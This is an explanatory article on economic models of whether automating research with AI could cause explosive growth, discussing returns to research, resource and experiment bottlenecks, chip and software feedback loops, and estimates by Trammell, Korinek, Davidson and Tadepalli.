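Full automation would remove the shortage of workers, but some essential tasks might still be very hard to improve. Aghion and colleagues compare computers with power plants. The fastest computer of 2016 performed more than 100 billion times as many operations per second as Colossus, the British codebreaking machine of 1943, while power plants became only modestly more efficient. No amount of intelligence can get around Carnot's theorem, which limits how much of the heat from burning fuel any engine can turn into useful work.

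Aghion and colleagues conclude that human-only or hard-to-improve tasks, if essential, would rule out a Type II explosion and perhaps leave little growth at all. They allow that if machines can do the hard tasks cheaply, the economy can keep growing by building more machines. For example, a second power plant doubles the supply of electricity even if it is no more efficient than the first. Growth can accelerate if the hard tasks also improve, even a little.

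Benjamin Jones doubts that many services can expand in this way. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not shorten journeys and could lengthen them by causing traffic jams. Much faster travel would require new kinds of vehicle. For tasks like this, the limit on output depends on how quickly research can find alternatives.

Building more machines also requires land, minerals and energy. Trammell and Korinek reply that limited resources can rule out an explosion and still allow a very large acceleration. Suppose that natural resources are fixed and always earn 5% of income, and that capital currently earns about a third. Because some output is reinvested as capital, output grows 1/(1 − capital's share) times as fast as technology, or about 1.5 times as fast today. With full automation, capital would earn the remaining 95%, and output would grow 1/0.05, or 20,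 times as fast as technology. If technology grew 1.5% a year, output would then grow 30% a year, compared with a little over 2% now.

The 5% share stays constant only if the elasticity of substitution between resources and other inputs is exactly one. If it is lower, resources take a growing share of income as they become scarcer, the multiplier shrinks, and output eventually reaches a ceiling. A small resource share today therefore does not show that resources will remain a minor constraint.

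How soon these limits would matter depends on how far away the ceiling is. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review of arguments for and against explosive growth, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) complain that people who appeal to physical limits or fixed resources rarely calculate how much acceleration those limits would allow. For example, a ceiling at 1,000 times current output would leave room for about 26 years of growth at 30%. Bayesian Investor expects bottlenecks to persist after 2030, but mostly involving things like energy rather than human labor.

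Trammell argued in 2025 that measured GDP growth might not accelerate even if the economy's productive capacity did. The statistics weight each product by its current share of spending, so if people spend most of their money on newly invented products, a huge increase in the supply of older ones adds little to measured growth.

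## Can automated research outrun ideas getting harder to find?

Even if machines did all the research, discovery could slow because the remaining ideas were harder to find. Aghion and colleagues call this a search limit, and it appears as a low φ in the idea production function. Whether AI could raise φ depends on why ideas are getting harder to find.

Ideas may be getting harder to find because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. Aghion and colleagues expect this problem to affect AI too, since being better at research does not increase the number of discoveries left to make. It could also limit an AI's attempts to improve itself. The other possible reason is the "burden of knowledge", an idea from Benjamin Jones's earlier work. As knowledge accumulates, new researchers have more to learn before they can contribute, and each person can master a smaller share of the whole. An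 AI that could absorb far more of what is already known might escape this burden.

### What past research implies

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) compared the growth of technology with the growth of research effort. Its estimates imply that r, the returns to research, is about 1/3 for the economy as a whole. Research effort therefore has to grow by about 3% a year to keep technology growing by 1% a year.

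If people still make all the goods, automated research leads to a Type II explosion only if r is above 1, so 1/3 falls well short. Machines already do part of the work in goods production, which strengthens the feedback. With σ and λ both equal to 1, an r of 1/3 means that φ is −2. If machines do all the research, the strength of the feedback loop is then

γ = 1/[3(1 − α)].

When α is 1/3, roughly capital's current share of income, γ is 0.5. A 1% improvement in technology then supports further improvements of 0.5%, 0.25%, and so on, for a total of about 2%. For γ to pass 1, machines would also have to do more than two thirds of the tasks in goods production.

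A large temporary acceleration is still possible. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That is about the number of human researchers in the world, and the capacity of these chips has doubled about every ten months. But with r at 1/3, ten times as much research effort would eventually make technology only a little over twice as advanced as it would otherwise be.

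The estimate of r combines λ, which measures how well research scales with more researchers, and φ, and Trammell and Korinek point out that the data do not separate the two. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes how individual products may get harder to improve, but entrepreneurs may then replace them with new products that are easier to improve. In that case, slow progress on old products would not show that ideas in general are running out.

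### Could r be higher for AI researchers?

Bloom and colleagues' estimate describes human researchers, who have separate brains and exchange information slowly. Extra computing power can instead go into a larger AI system whose parts communicate quickly. Trammell and Korinek suggest that research might then scale better, which would raise λ. A larger system might also consider combinations of ideas too big for one person to think about, which would make ideas easier to find and raise φ.

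AI developers could also run many copies of their best model. Human research has expanded by recruiting more of the population, and the economists Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that the average ability of researchers has fallen as a result. Trammell and Korinek report that, without this decline, Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of r is about 3/5. In the calculation above, with α at 1/3, this estimate would raise γ from 0.5 to 0.9, just short of an explosion.

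The highest estimates of r are for the technologies that AI depends on. Chips have improved about five times as fast as the semiconductor research workforce has grown, which implies an r of about 5 if none of that improvement came from research outside the industry. For AI software, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that progress has probably outpaced the growth of research effort, which would put r above 1. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organization GovAI compares several such estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), including 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

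These software estimates may be too high because they mostly measure research effort by the number of researchers, who also had a fast-growing supply of chips for experiments. If the extra chips produced part of the progress, researchers alone would have achieved less.

### Experiments, data and parallel work

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes how the conventional model predicts an explosion from past growth rates. If algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, the model implies that automated research will accelerate. But this prediction assumes that millions of AI researchers working at once would be as useful as the past record suggests.

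Some work has to happen in sequence. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* suggests that a research team, however large or brilliant, might be unable to double an assembly line's efficiency in five minutes. If research has such a maximum speed, growth can be at most Type I. Trammell and Korinek add that the maximum might rise as technology advances, for example because better computers allow more work in parallel, but they consider the size of this effect speculative.

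Benjamin Jones similarly argues that researchers need experiments, because any set of facts is compatible with infinitely many theories and they need new facts to choose between them. If an AI concluded that it needed a larger particle collider to test a theory, it would have to wait for people or machines to build one. Simulations could replace some experiments, but only where researchers already understand the system well enough to simulate it.

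AI may also need information that only ordinary economic activity produces. Language models improved quickly partly because developers could train them on the huge store of human writing already on the internet. Trammell and Korinek suggest that further progress may require data on what people learn while doing their jobs. In that case, the pace of research would depend on the size of the whole economy, and adding more virtual researchers would eventually achieve little.

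### When AI does only part of the research

If research tasks are complements, the tasks left to people limit discovery, just as they limit goods production. If the elasticity of substitution is one half and machines do half of the research tasks in unlimited quantities, research output can rise at most fourfold, even if all the human researchers move to the other half. At this elasticity, if machines do a share β of the tasks, the limit is 1/(1 − β)² times the original output.

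With r at 1/3, a fourfold rise in research output would eventually make technology about 59% more advanced than otherwise, but it would not change the long-run growth rate. To raise that rate, machines have to keep taking over tasks. If they take over 1% of the remaining research tasks each year, the limit rises by about 2% a year, and technology can grow by about 0.7% a year with a fixed number of researchers. Aghion and colleagues conclude that continuing automation could replace population growth in sustaining economic growth.

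An explosion requires automation to spread faster as technology advances. If r is 1/3, each doubling of technology takes eight times as much work as the last. To keep up, the limit on research output has to rise eightfold, so machines have to take over about 65% of the remaining tasks each time technology doubles. That share falls to about 25% if r is 1.2 and about 7% if r is 5. There must also be enough machines to do all the newly automated tasks.

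### Chips, software and the rest of the economy

Because r differs so much between technologies, a model with a single stock of technology may be misleading. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research sectors that improve one another. Better chips and software allow more AI research, which leads to better chips and software. Higher output also pays for more chips and research. Growth explodes if these two feedbacks together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research.

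Davidson, Halperin and colleagues summarize the results in a column for general readers, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. They write that the condition depends on labor's share of income, the returns to research in each technology and the share of tasks that AI takes over in each sector.

A simplified calculation with round numbers shows how the feedback adds up. Suppose that AI takes over a fraction f of the tasks people now do in every sector. The amount of work that AI can do depends on the number of chips, the quality of each chip and the efficiency of the software. If the amount of AI work rises by 1%, the effects are:

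- **Better chips.** Research effort rises by f percent. With an r of 5, chips eventually improve by 5f percent.
- **Better software.** With an r of 1.2, software improves by 1.2f percent.
- **More chips.** Output rises by f percent because AI does more of the work, and by another 0.5f percent because general technology improves. The economy can therefore afford 1.5f percent more chips.

Together, these effects increase the amount of AI work by 7.7f percent. This is more than the original 1% if f is above 1/7.7, or 13%, the same threshold that Davidson and colleagues report for equal automation in every sector. Chip research contributes the most. Automating 1% of its tasks strengthens the feedback as much as automating 5% of the tasks in goods production. The threshold is much lower than in the one-technology model mainly because r is high for chips. If half of the past progress in chips came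 from research in other industries, so that r was 2.5, the threshold in this calculation would rise to 19%.

| What AI takes over | Result in Davidson and colleagues' model |
|---|---|
| 8% of tasks in every sector | Long-run growth doubles |
| 13% of tasks in every sector | Threshold for a Type II explosion |
| All software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors | Infinite output within six years |

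The six-year figure comes from a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, and it applies only to the case in the last row. An economy just above the 13% threshold might take many decades to reach infinite output.

All three results assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one, so human tasks never limit output. If tasks are complements, each additional AI worker adds less than the one before, and the acceleration fades. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important, but they find that an explosion can still happen if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. With complements, however, 13% automation is no longer sufficient, because the result depends on how quickly automation continues afterward.

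### Is AI research automating itself fast enough?

Tadepalli tries to measure this speed for AI research, using a version of Aghion and colleagues' task model with computer chips in place of capital. Tadepalli holds the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed, so any acceleration has to come from better software. Software can become more capable, which lets AI do more of the research tasks, or more efficient, which lets each chip do more work on the tasks AI can already do.

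Progress accelerates indefinitely only if AI efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks hold back research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks without doing more work in total. Each has its own version of r, and both values must be above 1.

Tadepalli estimates AI capability using time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In data published in January 2026, the longest time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. Given assumptions about the mix of short and long research tasks, each doubling of the time horizon automates about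 60% of the remaining human work.

The resulting estimate of r is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency. At 1.07, doubling the total research ever done makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and anything below 2 would be too little for an explosion. When Tadepalli varies the inputs across the range of published evidence, both values exceed 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak to support one. Efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, since it has the lower value in 80% of simulations. Estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten or more, and they account for most of the uncertainty.

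The model also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. If the number of chips is fixed, a shortage of them could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held. But the model may also understate how much AI could speed up research, because it treats an AI with better judgment than any human researcher as merely more efficient.

### Would faster innovation still be profitable?

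Research also needs funding, and very fast innovation could end a company's monopoly on a new product before the profits cover the cost of inventing it. In the appendix to their chapter, Aghion and colleagues model innovation in two steps. First a broad new technology appears, and then people invent a product that uses it. AI speeds up only the first step. They argue that as the wait for new technologies shrinks to zero, people stop investing in the second step and growth falls to zero.

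The equations in the appendix support only the weaker conclusion that speeding up the first step can reduce research, and perhaps slow growth, but cannot stop growth altogether. A company loses its monopoly only when people finish inventing the next product. If nobody did this research, the existing product would stay profitable forever, so a better one would be well worth inventing. Some human research therefore continues however quickly new technologies appear, as long as it was worthwhile in the first place.

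Aghion and colleagues add that growth could again become explosive if AI could do the second step too. Trammell and Korinek are less sure that full automation would remove the problem. In several existing models, capital does all the research, yet growth does not explode because companies would not invest if their profits disappeared too soon. Governments could reduce this obstacle by paying for research directly.

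### How much research does AI do now?

AI companies report that AI already speeds up their research. But Tadepalli points out that each company publishes different statistics, and that no agreed measure exists of how automated AI research is.

Time horizons do not directly measure the share of research AI does. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has sorted its own research on AI models into 378 types of task and rated how far AI can do each one. Anthropic has published only overall shares, so outsiders cannot use the ratings to estimate which tasks are holding research back.

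Trammell and Korinek cite Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who compared 11 groups of jobs and found that scientists and researchers were the most exposed to language models. Exposure measures how much of a job AI could speed up, not how much AI already does.
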